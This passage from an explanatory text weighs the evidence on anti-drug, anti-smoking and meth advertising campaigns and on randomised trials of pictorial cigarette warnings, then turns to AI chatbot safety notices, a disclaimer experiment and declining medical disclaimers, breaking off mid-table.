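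Evaluators can avoid relying on memory by measuring how much advertising each region received. They usually count gross rating points, where 100 points mean that the average person in the audience had one chance to see an advertisement. A teenager's attitude to drugs cannot change the regional total. But a teenager who watches television every evening is assigned the same figure as a neighbour who never does. Regions that receive more advertising may also differ in other ways.

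### The federal anti-drug campaign

Congress gave the White House's Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) more than $1.2 billion between 1998 and 2004 for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign. The campaign mainly aimed to stop teenagers from starting to use drugs, especially marijuana. Its main phase began in September 1999 and covered the whole country, so the evaluators relied on how much of the campaign people remembered having seen or heard.

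*Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reports the main results. Interviewers visited a national sample of young people up to four times between 1999 and 2004. The number interviewed fell from 8,117 in the first round to 5,126 in the fourth, partly because participants left the study when they turned 19. About 65% of those selected took part at the start, and 86% to 93% of those still eligible took part in each later round.

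The interviewers played recent campaign advertisements on a laptop, along with some that had never been broadcast, and asked how often the young person had seen each one. According to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, 11% claimed to have seen an unbroadcast advertisement and 45% a broadcast one. Recall was therefore partly false but mostly reflected real viewing. However, it did not closely track the amount of advertising. *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006), the final report to the government, found that the share who recalled seeing a campaign television advertisement at least weekly doubled from 37% in 2000 to 74% in early 2004, while the campaign's purchases of youth advertising rose by only about a fifth.

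To make the exposure groups comparable, the evaluators used propensity scores:

1. They estimated each person's probability of having a given level of exposure from characteristics such as family life, school performance, television habits, friends' marijuana use and taste for risk. This probability is the propensity score.
2. They used the scores to weight the answers so that the low-exposure and high-exposure groups had a similar mix of these characteristics, and checked that the mix really was similar.
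3. They compared the weighted groups' beliefs and behaviour at the same interview and about a year later.

This method adjusts for many characteristics at once, as the invented-town example did for supervision alone, but it cannot adjust for characteristics that nobody measured. The comparison a year later covers teenagers who had not yet used marijuana, so their later use could not have caused their earlier recall of the ads.

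Most results showed no effect. These are the figures from the final report for teenagers who had never used marijuana, after adjustment:

| Campaign television advertisements recalled per month | Fewer than 1 | 1 to 3 | 4 to 11 | 12 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thought that few other young people used marijuana regularly (same interview) | 62.8% | 59.2% | 56.9% | 55.9% |
| Had started using marijuana by the next interview | 10.4% | 12.2% | 11.8% | 12.1% |

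The evaluators summarised each relationship with a statistic called gamma, which runs from −1 to +1. For starting marijuana use, consider every pair of teenagers in which only one started and one had seen more advertisements than the other. Gamma is the share of these pairs in which the more exposed teenager started, minus the share in which the less exposed one did. Over the whole period it was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.10). Even if gamma were −0.05, the value in that interval most favourable to the campaign, the less exposed teenager would have started in only 52.5% of pairs, so the data are compatible with at most a small benefit from seeing more advertisements.

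Hornik and colleagues also found signs of harm. Exposure in the third round predicted starting marijuana use by the fourth, with a gamma of 0.11 (0.00 to 0.22). In the final report, this result comes almost entirely from people interviewed in early 2003 and again in early 2004, for whom gamma was 0.19, compared with 0.01 in the rest of the sample. Few of the least exposed people in the 2003–2004 group had started using marijuana, which helped to produce the unfavourable result, and Orwin and colleagues could not explain why the number was so low.

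The final report gives 48 estimates of delayed effects, covering six outcomes, two measures of exposure and four periods. If the campaign had no effect, we would expect two or three to be significant at the 5% level by chance, about half of them favourable. Seven were significant, all of them unfavourable. The outcomes overlap, so the seven results are not independent, but chance alone is a poor explanation for the pattern. An unmeasured difference between the exposure groups could still explain it, so the evidence that the advertisements failed to help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

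Almost everyone saw some of the campaign, so the comparison tests the effect of seeing more advertisements rather than the effect of having a campaign. If the first few viewings had the whole effect, or if teenagers passed the message on to friends who had seen less, the groups would look alike even though the campaign worked. Orwin and colleagues consider the first possibility unlikely because the campaign's planners had assumed that repetition mattered. They also tested whether the campaign worked indirectly, through parents. Parents who recalled more advertisements talked more with their children about drugs, but there was little sign that this changed what the children believed or did.

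Judging the campaign by national trends would have led to different conclusions in different years. In the same survey, past-month marijuana use rose from 7.8% in 2000 to 9.6% in 2002, then fell to 8.4% in 2003 and early 2004. School surveys showed a decline that began before the campaign's main phase.

### Did the advertisements make drug use seem common?

A warning can backfire by suggesting that many people do the thing it warns against. The evaluators proposed that the anti-drug advertisements carried an explicit message that marijuana is harmful and an implicit one that drug use is widespread. Teenagers who took in the implicit message might see marijuana as normal and become more willing to try it.

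Interim results had already raised this concern. Hornik, Maklan and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign*, found that greater exposure predicted weaker intentions to avoid marijuana, although its effect on use was not significant. The evaluators then began analysing beliefs about other young people's marijuana use as a separate outcome. As the table shows, teenagers who recalled more advertisements were less likely to think that few others used it. Of the teenagers who thought that at least some of their peers used it regularly, 21% started within a year, compared with 9% of those who did not think so.

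These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference the mechanism could explain. The share who thought that few others used marijuana was 6.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. If the risk of starting rose from 9% to 21% for that 6.9% of the group, the group's overall rate would rise by about 0.8 points. The observed difference was 1.7 points, so the mechanism could account for about half of it. But this calculation assumes that beliefs cause the whole gap between 9% and 21%. Part of the gap may instead come from friends, because some teenagers think that their peers use marijuana because their friends do, and those friends may also offer it to them.

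The mechanism might also explain why the unfavourable result appeared after the campaign changed. In October 2002, partly in response to the interim findings, ONDCP focused its youth advertising on marijuana's harms and raised its main target age from 11–14 to 14–16. Harder-hitting advertisements could make the problem seem more widespread. The evaluators call this explanation speculative, and GAO could not reach a conclusion about it.

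### ONDCP's objections and the redesigned campaign

ONDCP called the evaluation "deeply flawed". It argued that large advertisers rarely try to prove that exposure causes behaviour, because it is so difficult. GAO replied that ONDCP had described the evaluation as the way to find out whether the campaign worked, and that the three more favourable studies ONDCP cited used the same kind of exposure comparison.

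Two of those studies concerned this campaign. One followed about 4,100 students in South Dakota and found less marijuana use among those who both saw the advertisements weekly and took an extended drug-prevention course. Neither the course nor the advertisements had a substantial effect alone. The other, in Lexington and Knoxville, found that the first six months of the 2002 advertisements reduced marijuana use among teenagers who sought out intense experiences, but not among others. Both findings could be consistent with the national result, because a benefit in a small group can disappear in a national average.

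ONDCP also suggested that interviewing teenagers repeatedly about drugs might itself have made drug use seem common. GAO replied that officials should have stopped the study if they believed this, but that does not address whether the explanation is true. A better answer is that the study interviewed teenagers at every level of exposure, so the interviews could have raised marijuana use across the whole sample but cannot easily explain why those who remembered more advertisements did worse.

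GAO judged the evaluation credible and advised Congress to consider limiting funding until ONDCP could show that the campaign worked. The survey had found about 30% fewer eligible households than expected, but its estimates of drug use were close to those of another national household survey. The auditors acknowledged that teenagers with drug problems might have avoided both surveys.

By then ONDCP had changed the advertisements again, launching "Above the Influence" in November 2005, which presented avoiding drugs as a form of independence. A later study by Slater and colleagues, quoted by Drug Policy Facts, found that greater exposure to the campaign predicted less uptake of marijuana, with no sign of the earlier unfavourable effect. Like the earlier evaluation, the study relied on remembered exposure, so the same caution applies to both results.

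### Regional exposure and the "truth" campaign

The anti-smoking campaign "truth", launched in 2000 by the American Legacy Foundation, ran advertisements that showed how tobacco companies marketed cigarettes, rather than telling teenagers not to smoke. *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence* (Farrelly and colleagues, 2005) measured exposure by how much of this advertising reached each region. It combined this measure with annual surveys of about 50,000 students in 8th, 10th and 12th grade from 1997 to 2002.

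Smoking among these students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and the researchers credited the campaign with about 22% of the decline. Such a share comes from three steps. The evaluator estimates how smoking changed with regional exposure, uses that relationship to predict smoking in 2002 with no exposure, and divides the gap between the predicted and actual rates by the total decline:

Share = (predicted rate without the campaign − actual rate) ÷ (rate in 1999 − actual rate)

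A share of 22% implies a predicted rate of about 19.6%, because (19.6 − 18.0) ÷ (25.3 − 18.0) = 1.6 ÷ 7.3, or about 22%.

This is much less than the campaign would get from a projected trend. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews prevention programmes, reports that youth smoking fell by 3.2% a year before the launch and 6.8% a year afterwards. It also reports a total fall of 36% from 1997 to 2002, which implies a faster earlier decline of about 5% a year. The choice matters:

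| Assumed course after 1999 | Expected rate in 2002 | Gap from the actual 18.0% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further decline | 25.3% | 7.3 points |
| Decline of 3.2% a year | 22.9% | 4.9 points |
| Decline of 5% a year | 21.7% | 3.7 points |
| Regional estimate without "truth" | 19.6% | 1.6 points |

Comparing smoking rates with the trend projections counts the effects of everything else that changed after 1999, including higher cigarette prices, as effects of the campaign. The regional comparison is better because a price rise that affected the whole country equally cannot explain why smoking fell more in regions with more advertising.

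Local changes can still bias the estimate. If the regions with the most exposure were also in states with strong tobacco-control programmes, the estimate would attribute some of those programmes' effect to the "truth" campaign. It would also overstate the campaign's effect if smoking was already falling faster in those regions. An evaluator can control for state taxes and spending, and can check whether the regions had similar trends before 2000. It is harder to rule out that the advertisements made students less willing to admit smoking, because that effect would also be largest where exposure was highest.

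Predicting what would have happened without the campaign is also hard, because few if any regions have no exposure after a national launch. The evaluator has to extend the relationship between exposure and behaviour from the regions observed down to zero exposure. A straight line will understate the campaign's total effect if the first advertisements have the greatest effect, and may overstate it if advertising works only above some minimum amount.

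*Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) also linked a later FDA anti-smoking campaign with lower odds of starting to smoke. The study followed 5,185 young people between 2013 and 2016. Following the same people shows who started smoking, which surveys of different students each year cannot do.

The content of the advertisements may explain why "truth" seemed to succeed where the anti-drug campaign did not. Newswise's *Youth smoking prevention campaign increases accuracy of teens' peer smoking perceptions* describes research that linked "truth" with more accurate beliefs about how many teenagers smoke, but found no such link for "Think. Don't Smoke", a Philip Morris campaign in which young role models gave their reasons for not smoking. An anti-smoking campaign therefore need not make smoking seem common.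 But the main evaluations of "truth" and the anti-drug campaign measured exposure differently, so the contrast may partly reflect their methods. Analysing the anti-drug campaign by regional exposure would help separate these explanations.

### The Montana Meth Project

In 2005 the businessman Thomas Siebel founded the Montana Meth Project, which used graphic advertisements to discourage teenagers from trying methamphetamine. On its *About Us* page, the project credits its work with a 77% reduction in first-time teenage use since it began, citing a 2021 state survey. It also reports a 63% fall in teenage use in an earlier survey. Other states adopted the programme.

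These are before-and-after comparisons. A 77% fall over 16 years is about 9% a year, so if use had already been falling at that rate, the whole reduction could have happened without the advertisements. The economist Mark Anderson tested this in *Does Information Matter?* (2010), using surveys of high school students. Once he accounted for the decline that had begun before 2005, he could not distinguish the project's effect from zero. He got the same result when he compared Montana with states that had no such campaign.

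Anderson also examined admissions to drug treatment and found no discernible effect among Montanans aged 15 to 29, according to the University of Washington's *New research shows massive ad campaign didn't reduce meth use* (2010). He thought it more likely that increased policing before the campaign had caused the decline, or that word had already spread about what the drug did to people. In the second case, information about the danger may have reduced use, but it came from people's own observation rather than the advertisements.

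Montana Mint reports that a later study by Anderson, covering eight states with Meth Project campaigns, again found little evidence of an effect on high school students. The study did find some evidence of reduced meth use among white students. That could be a real benefit, but testing several groups will sometimes produce an apparent effect in one of them by chance.

### Does marijuana use fall when perceived risk rises?

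Many campaigns assume that people who see a drug as more dangerous will use it less. The best-known support comes from Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of American students. Its researchers asked 12th graders whether people who smoke marijuana regularly run a "great risk" of harming themselves, and whether they had used it in the past year:

| Year | Saw great risk in regular use | Used marijuana in the past year |
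| --- | --- | --- |
| 1978 | 35% | 50% |
| 1991 | 79% | 24% |
| 1996 | 60% | 36% |
| 2005 | 58% | 34% |
| 2019 | 30% | 36% |

Until the mid-1990s, students' marijuana use moved in the opposite direction to perceived risk. Bachman, Johnston and O'Malley (1998), in *Explaining Recent Increases in Students' Marijuana Use*, tested other explanations. Students who skipped school, went out often in the evening or had little religious commitment were more likely to use marijuana. Changes in these factors could not account for the national rises and falls in use, but changes in perceived risk and disapproval could.

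Suppose that in one school, 10% of students who see great risk use marijuana, compared with 50% of the others. If the share who see great risk rises from 40% to 70%, and the rate of use within each group stays the same, overall use falls from 34% to 22%. The whole decline comes from students moving into the group that sees great risk.

Behaviour can also change beliefs. Teenagers who try marijuana and come to no obvious harm may decide that it is safe, and regular users have a motive to think so. This probably explains some of the difference between users and non-users, but it cannot explain the whole national change in beliefs. Between 1978 and 1991, use fell by 26 percentage points, while the share of students who saw great risk rose by 44 points. If beliefs depended only on students' own use, that share could have risen by no more than 26 points, even if every user denied the risk and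 every non-user accepted it.

A common cause is harder to rule out. If marijuana became less acceptable in the 1980s, students might have avoided it for that reason and also become more likely to call it dangerous. Disapproval and perceived risk rose together, so it is hard to tell from the surveys which one changed behaviour. Perceived risk began to fall in 1992, a year before use began to rise, but this is only weak evidence that perceived risk affected use, because a shift in norms could have changed beliefs sooner than behaviour.

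ONDCP relied on the link between perceived risk and drug use when it planned its campaign. According to GAO, ONDCP aimed to have 80% of young people regard regular drug use as harmful by 2002, and later proposed using Monitoring the Future's risk question to track the redesigned advertisements.

The relationship between perceived risk and marijuana use no longer held after 2005. By 2019, the share of 12th graders who saw great risk in regular use had fallen by 28 points, but the share who had used marijuana had risen by only 2. From 1978 to 1991, use had fallen by about 0.6 points for each one-point rise in perceived risk. At that rate, use would have risen by about 17 points after 2005, to roughly half of all 12th graders.

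Perceived risk may still affect marijuana use, and something else may have kept use down. Teenagers were smoking fewer cigarettes and going out less, and both smoking and going out had long been associated with marijuana use. The spread of legalization may also have changed how risky marijuana seemed to many students who had no wish to try it. In either case, a campaign that raised perceived risk would not necessarily have reduced use as much as the older surveys suggested.

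## Randomising the warning, and what a trial leaves unanswered

Comparisons between teenagers who saw more and fewer anti-drug advertisements are unreliable because family, friends and taste for risk all affect how many they see. A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets the warning. If researchers assign half of a group of smokers to picture warnings at random, the two halves should on average be alike in everything else, including characteristics that nobody measured. If the state raises its cigarette tax during the trial, or smoking is already becoming less acceptable, both halves experience the change, so subtracting one half's quit rate from the other's removes its effect.

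A control group can change how a result is interpreted. Stone, Mincercavage and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels*, gave 180 Marlboro smokers free packs of their usual cigarettes for 45 days, with either a picture or a text warning. Compared with before the trial, smoking rose by almost 3 cigarettes a day in the picture group and over 3 in the text group, probably because the cigarettes were free. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A before-and-after comparison of the picture group alone would have suggested that the pictures increased smoking.

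Each smoker in that trial also used red, gold and plain packs in turn, so the researchers could separate the effect of the pack from that of the warning, which nobody could do for the Australian law. Neither the pack nor the warning affected how much people smoked.

### Four weeks of picture warnings

Most experiments on pack warnings have measured what people think of them. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined 37 experiments involving 33,613 people, but only one, with 56 smokers, had measured smoking.

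Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, ran a much larger trial, with 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina. Participants brought in about a week's supply of cigarettes at each visit, and staff stuck the assigned warnings on the packs. One group got pictures and text across the top half of the front and back. The other got one of the existing American text warnings on the side. The results after four weeks, with 95% confidence intervals for the differences, were:

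| | Text | Pictures | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to quit, for at least a day | 34.0% | 40.0% | 6.0 points (about 2 to 10) |
| Had not smoked for at least a week at the end | 3.8% | 5.7% | 1.9 points (0.1 to 3.7) |

The evidence on quit attempts is fairly strong, but it is weaker on quitting because it depends on about 61 people in one group compared with 41 in the other.

In the picture group, 27% had tried to quit in the month before the trial, and 40% tried during it. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole 13-point rise to the pictures, but attempts also rose in the text group, from 26% to 34%. Comparing the two groups during the trial gives a difference of 6 points. The weekly surveys may have made everyone think more about smoking, and they gave participants several chances to report an attempt.

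People may answer untruthfully even when their warnings are randomly assigned. Participants could see which warning they had, and someone with a gruesome picture on every pack might guess what the researchers hoped to hear. Brewer and colleagues did not check the answers with chemical tests.

The new warnings were also larger than the old ones, with different placement and wording, so the trial estimates the effect of the whole redesign rather than the pictures alone. A factorial trial, which tests each measure alone and in combination, can separate such effects. *Self-reported attention and responses to cigarette package labels* describes one in which 356 smokers received picture warnings, leaflets with advice on quitting, both or neither. With this design, researchers can estimate what each measure adds and whether the two reinforce each other.

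### Smokers who were not ready to quit

*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) describes a longer trial with specially made packs. The researchers recruited 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, participants bought cigarettes from the study's website in standard American packs, in blank olive packs with a text warning, or in packs with Australian picture warnings.

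Smokers with picture packs thought about quitting more often than those with standard packs, but they did not smoke noticeably less. After three months, 5.5% of the picture-pack group had gone 30 days without smoking, compared with 4.7% of the standard-pack group. Saliva tests for cotinine, available for two-thirds of participants, also showed no difference between the groups.

This trial was too small for its result to contradict the earlier one. The odds ratio for quitting was 1.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 3.79. If 4.7% of smokers quit with standard packs, that interval is consistent with quit rates from 1.6% to 15.7% with picture packs. The odds ratio of 1.53 in the trial by Brewer and colleagues would imply a rate of 7.0%, which is within that range.

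Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. A trial needs about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in quitting from 3.8% to 5.7%. Strong and colleagues had about 120 per group, which gives a chance of roughly 10%, and Brewer and colleagues had about 1,075, which gives a chance of a little over half. With power that low, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance. The true effect on quitting may therefore be below 1.9 percentage points.

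The pictures may also have had less effect in the San Diego trial. Brewer and colleagues accepted smokers who wanted to quit, and acknowledge that their volunteers may have been keener to quit than smokers in general. A warning may push people already considering quitting to try, while only making others think about it.

Participants in San Diego also got about half their cigarettes from other sources, despite a 15% discount on study packs. In the earlier trial, packs carried the assigned labels 85% of the time on average. If the effect is proportional to exposure, getting half one's cigarettes elsewhere would halve it.

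Measurement could also explain some of the difference. Strong and colleagues texted participants twice a day, and concern about health rose in all three groups. The questions may have acted as a warning to everyone, which would make the effect of the pictures harder to see. Some people who had quit for a week at the end of the four-week trial would probably have started smoking again by three months, and others may have exaggerated their success.

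### Little cigars and waterpipes

*Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors* (Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues, August 2025) reports a three-week trial with 1,029 American adults who smoked little cigars or cigarillos. Two groups regularly viewed an invented brand's pack on screen, one with a picture warning and the other with a text warning. A third group saw no pack.

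| | Pictures | Text | No warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intention to quit, from 1 to 4: before | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Intention to quit: after | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Tried to quit in the past week: before | 23.6% | 19.1% | 16.3% |
| Tried to quit in the past week: after | About 40% | About 30% | About 30% |

Intentions to quit rose significantly more in the picture group than in either of the other groups. The result for quit attempts is less clear. The picture group finished about 10 points ahead of the group that saw no warning, but it had started 7 points ahead, which can happen because random assignment makes groups equal only on average across many trials. Attempts rose significantly more with pictures than with text, but not significantly more than with no warning. Goldstein and colleagues report that adjusting for earlier attempts did not change the pattern of their results.

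The UNC School of Medicine, where several of the researchers work, announced the final figures of 40% and 30% without mentioning the difference at the start of the trial. The announcement also quoted one researcher describing the results as evidence about "real-world quitting behaviors", although participants saw the warnings on a screen, not on the cigars they bought.

Text warnings did no better than no warning in this trial. However, participants in all three groups had often seen text warnings on real packs in the previous month, so the trial cannot show what would happen if those warnings had never existed.

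Two studies of waterpipes (hookahs) reached different conclusions about whether a picture warning changes how people smoke. Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*, had 100 people smoke in a laboratory twice, first without a warning and then with one. The median number of puffs fell from 95 to 84, and the rise in exhaled carbon monoxide was 22% smaller. The session without a warning always came first, so any other change between visits, such as participants getting used to the laboratory, would look like an effect of the warning.

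*Effect of graphic warning label on acute changes in waterpipe tobacco smoking* (Brinkman, Mehta and colleagues, October 2025) reports a trial with a randomised control group. All 92 participants first smoked with a blank label on the hose. At the second visit, half had a picture warning and the rest had a blank label again. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they smoked, how much carbon monoxide they exhaled or how harmful they thought smoking was.

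The order of the sessions may not explain the first study's result, because smoking did not change significantly between visits in Brinkman's control group either. With 46 people per group, the trial could also have missed a modest effect. Neither study can show how repeated exposure outside a laboratory would affect smoking.

### Hiding the pack

The San Diego trial did find a clear change in one behaviour. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers* (Pierce, Kealey and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of smokers who hid their packs at least some of the time rose from 41% to 57% within four weeks of receiving picture packs. The share hardly changed among those with standard packs. When the picture group went back to standard packs, hiding returned to its earlier level within a month. Blank packs caused no significant increase, so the pictures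 were responsible rather than the missing branding.

Smokers may have hidden their packs because of how other people reacted. Hiding increased gradually, whereas smokers who were simply disgusted by the pictures would probably have hidden the packs at once. Of 85 people in the picture group who answered questions at the end, 26 described family, friends or others reacting badly to the packs, and 11 mentioned more pressure to quit. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not interview the onlookers.

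Such reactions might differ if every pack carried a picture. Friends might stop commenting once the pictures became familiar, which would weaken the effect on smokers. But if many smokers hid their packs, smoking might seem less common and less acceptable, including to children, though fewer people would see the warnings.

A trial that assigns individual smokers to different packs cannot measure these changes in norms, because the participants are too small a share of smokers to cause them. Even if norms did change, they would affect the control group too, so comparing the groups would miss that part of the effect. Researchers could instead assign whole towns, but they would need many towns and would have to stop people from buying cigarettes elsewhere.

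Picture warnings may work partly by getting smokers to talk about them. In *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts*, Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the four-week trial and linked the extra quit attempts to greater attention, unpleasant feelings and more talk about the warnings. They found no sign that the pictures worked by making smoking seem riskier. But they randomised the warnings and not the conversations, so the smokers who talked more may already have been keener to quit.

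### People who never start, and warnings that wear off

Pack trials recruit smokers, so they cannot measure whether warnings stop people from starting. Brinkman and colleagues point out that repeating their experiment with people who do not smoke waterpipes would be unethical. Researchers could show cigarette warnings to teenagers and follow them for a year. But if the warnings cut the share who start from 1.0% to 0.8%, as in Chipty's hypothetical policy, a trial would need about 35,000 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

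Trials lasting a few weeks or months also cannot show whether a warning loses its effect over the years. Long-term evidence comes mainly from surveys without random assignment. According to the systematic review *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, surveys by Borland and colleagues (2009) found that both picture and text warnings lost some of their effect over time, though the effects of Canadian warnings lasted better than those of British ones. Governments can introduce new warnings to regain attention. In 2024 Canada became the first country to put warnings on individual cigarettes, as *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings* describes.

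### From a trial to a population

A rough conversion from a trial to a whole country multiplies three numbers:

Fall in prevalence = share of adults who smoke × extra share of smokers who quit × share of those who stay off cigarettes

Suppose that 12% of adults smoke, that picture warnings lead an extra 1.9% of smokers to quit, and that a quarter of these extra quitters never go back:

12% × 1.9% × 25% = 0.057%, or about 0.06 percentage points

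In a country with 100 million adults, 12 million smoke. The warnings lead 228,000 more of them to quit, and 57,000 stay off cigarettes. Each step depends on an assumption:

| Assumption | Basis | Why it might be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% of adults smoke | Chosen for illustration | The latest American figure, 9.1%, would give a fall of 0.04 points |
| An extra 1.9% of smokers quit | The four-week trial | The estimate is imprecise, and the volunteers may have been unusually keen to quit |
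| A quarter of them stay off | Chosen for illustration | The trial did not follow people after four weeks |
| They would otherwise have kept smoking | Not tested | The warning may only have led them to quit sooner |
| The warning has this effect once | Not tested | Smokers would see it for years, so the effect could build up or wear off |
| Nobody is deterred from starting | Not tested | Young people would see the packs too |

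Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the calculation | Fall in prevalence |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.06 points |
| Extra quitting is 0.1%, the bottom of the confidence interval | 0.003 points |
| Extra quitting is 3.7%, the top of the interval | 0.11 points |
| Half of the extra quitters stay off | 0.11 points |
| The effect repeats every four weeks for a year at full strength | 0.7 points |
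| The effect repeats, but halves each time | 0.11 points |
| The extra quitters would all have quit within a year anyway | None after a year |
| The warning also stops a tenth of new smokers from starting, for ten years | 0.21 points |

The last row assumes that 1.5% of the adult population turns 18 each year and that 10% of them would become smokers and keep smoking. Preventing a tenth of these would-be smokers from starting lowers prevalence by 0.015 points a year, or 0.15 points after ten years, in addition to the original 0.06. After four years, the effect on starting would be larger than the effect on quitting.

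The original answer means about 0.5% fewer smokers, close to the FDA's estimate of 0.4% from Canadian data. The match only weakly supports either figure, because assuming that half of the extra quitters stay off cigarettes would double the result. Only the row with a full-strength effect every four weeks gives a change close to what the CDC's yearly survey could detect.

Longer projections depend even more on what happens to young people. Tam, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated Prevalence of Smoking and Smoking-Attributable Mortality Associated With Graphic Health Warnings*, simulated American smoking and the deaths it causes from 2022 to 2100. Most people who will be young adults at the end of that period have not been born, so a four-week trial of current smokers provides little evidence about whether warnings would stop those people from starting.

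## What has been measured about AI warnings and safety features

AI companies and lawmakers use four kinds of measure to protect people who use chatbots, and public debate often treats them as one:

- Notices to users, such as error disclaimers, statements that a chatbot is not human, and reminders to take a break.
- Changes to how the model answers, such as training it to respond better to someone in distress.
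- Access limits, such as age restrictions and caps on daily use.
- Public disclosures, such as incident reports and system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's risks and safety tests.

Only notices and public disclosures are risk communication. A retrained model may protect users who never learn of the change, and a time limit works whether or not the user believes long sessions are harmful.

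Companies and governments tend to introduce all four at about the same time. In September 2025 OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to reroute sensitive conversations to other models. The company retrained ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, added break reminders, and described the changes in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) on 27 October. A California law on children's use of chatbots, known as Adam's Law, has a similar mixture, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026):

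| Kind of measure | OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Adam's Law, from July 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notices | Break reminders in long sessions | Usage reminders and repeated notices that the chatbot is AI |
| Changes to answers | Retraining, rerouting of sensitive conversations | Steps to prevent excessive flattery, romantic interest and claims to be human |
| Access limits | Parental controls | Default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day |
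| Public disclosures | System card addendum | A published child safety policy |

If teenagers' wellbeing improved after either package, an evaluator could not tell which part had helped. Australia's plain packs and larger warnings raised the same problem.

### An experiment on disclaimers and stated uncertainty

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested notices in a randomised experiment with 400 American adults recruited online. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans two jars held. They first answered each question without help, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. Correct answers earned a small bonus. The researchers deliberately supplied right and wrong advice about equally often.

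Participants saw the advice in one of four forms:

- **Plain advice:** a recommended answer with an explanation.
- **Disclaimer:** the same advice, followed by a sentence asking the reader to verify it.
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** the same advice, with red or pink marking the words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- **Implicit answer:** the reasoning without the final answer, which participants had to work out themselves.

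The disclaimer and the highlighting are notices, while the implicit answer is a change to how the model answers.

A good notice should stop people from following wrong advice without putting them off right advice. To measure this, Bo and colleagues took the cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice, and calculated:

Appropriate reliance ratio = share who followed right advice ÷ share who followed wrong advice

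A ratio of 1 means that people followed right and wrong advice equally often. The results for the LSAT questions were:

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

On these questions, the disclaimer made reliance more accurate. With the other two forms, people followed significantly less of the wrong advice, but they also seemed to follow less of the right advice, although that drop was not statistically significant. These two forms may mainly have lowered reliance in general.

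The disclaimer did not clearly improve reliance on the jar estimates. The share of people who moved more than halfway towards the advice fell from 80% to 74% when the advice was good and from 61% to 53% when it was bad, but neither change was significant. The LSAT result is also weak evidence, because its p-value of 0.04 is the only significant one among twelve comparisons of the ratio. The tests appear to be one-sided, since two equal rates have a p-value of 0.5, where a two-sided test would give about 1. A two-sided test would put the LSAT p-value at roughly 0.08. Participants' final scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

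Whether lower reliance is desirable depends on how often the AI is right. People make a mistake when they follow wrong advice or reject right advice. Applying the LSAT rates to 100 disagreements between a person and the AI gives these numbers of mistakes:

| Form of advice | AI right in 50 of 100 | AI right in 90 of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 45.0 | 36.2 |
| Disclaimer | 36.5 | 30.5 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 43.0 | 47.0 |
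| Implicit answer | 39.5 | 41.5 |

Highlighting slightly reduces mistakes when the AI is right half the time, but increases them by almost a third when it is right 90% of the time, because people reject so much good advice. It reduces mistakes only if the AI is right less than about 56% of the time. This calculation assumes that people would follow advice at the same rates however accurate the AI is, though they would probably come to trust a more accurate one. It also counts every mistake equally, although following wrong medical advice can do far more damage than ignoring a correct answer about jellybeans.

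On the LSAT questions, participants' confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had decided correctly. The disclaimer group was a partial exception, because its members who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right.

The median participant finished in under ten minutes, so the experiment measures how people respond to a new notice. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as users learn to ignore it, the way smokers learned to ignore pack warnings. They also point out that answering alone first may have made people more careful than they would be with a chatbot at home.

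### Medical disclaimers that largely disappeared

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, studied how often AI models include a medical disclaimer. Between February and April 2025, they asked models from five companies 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if the model stated, for example, that it was not qualified to give medical advice, but not if it only suggested seeing a doctor.

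| Year of the model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
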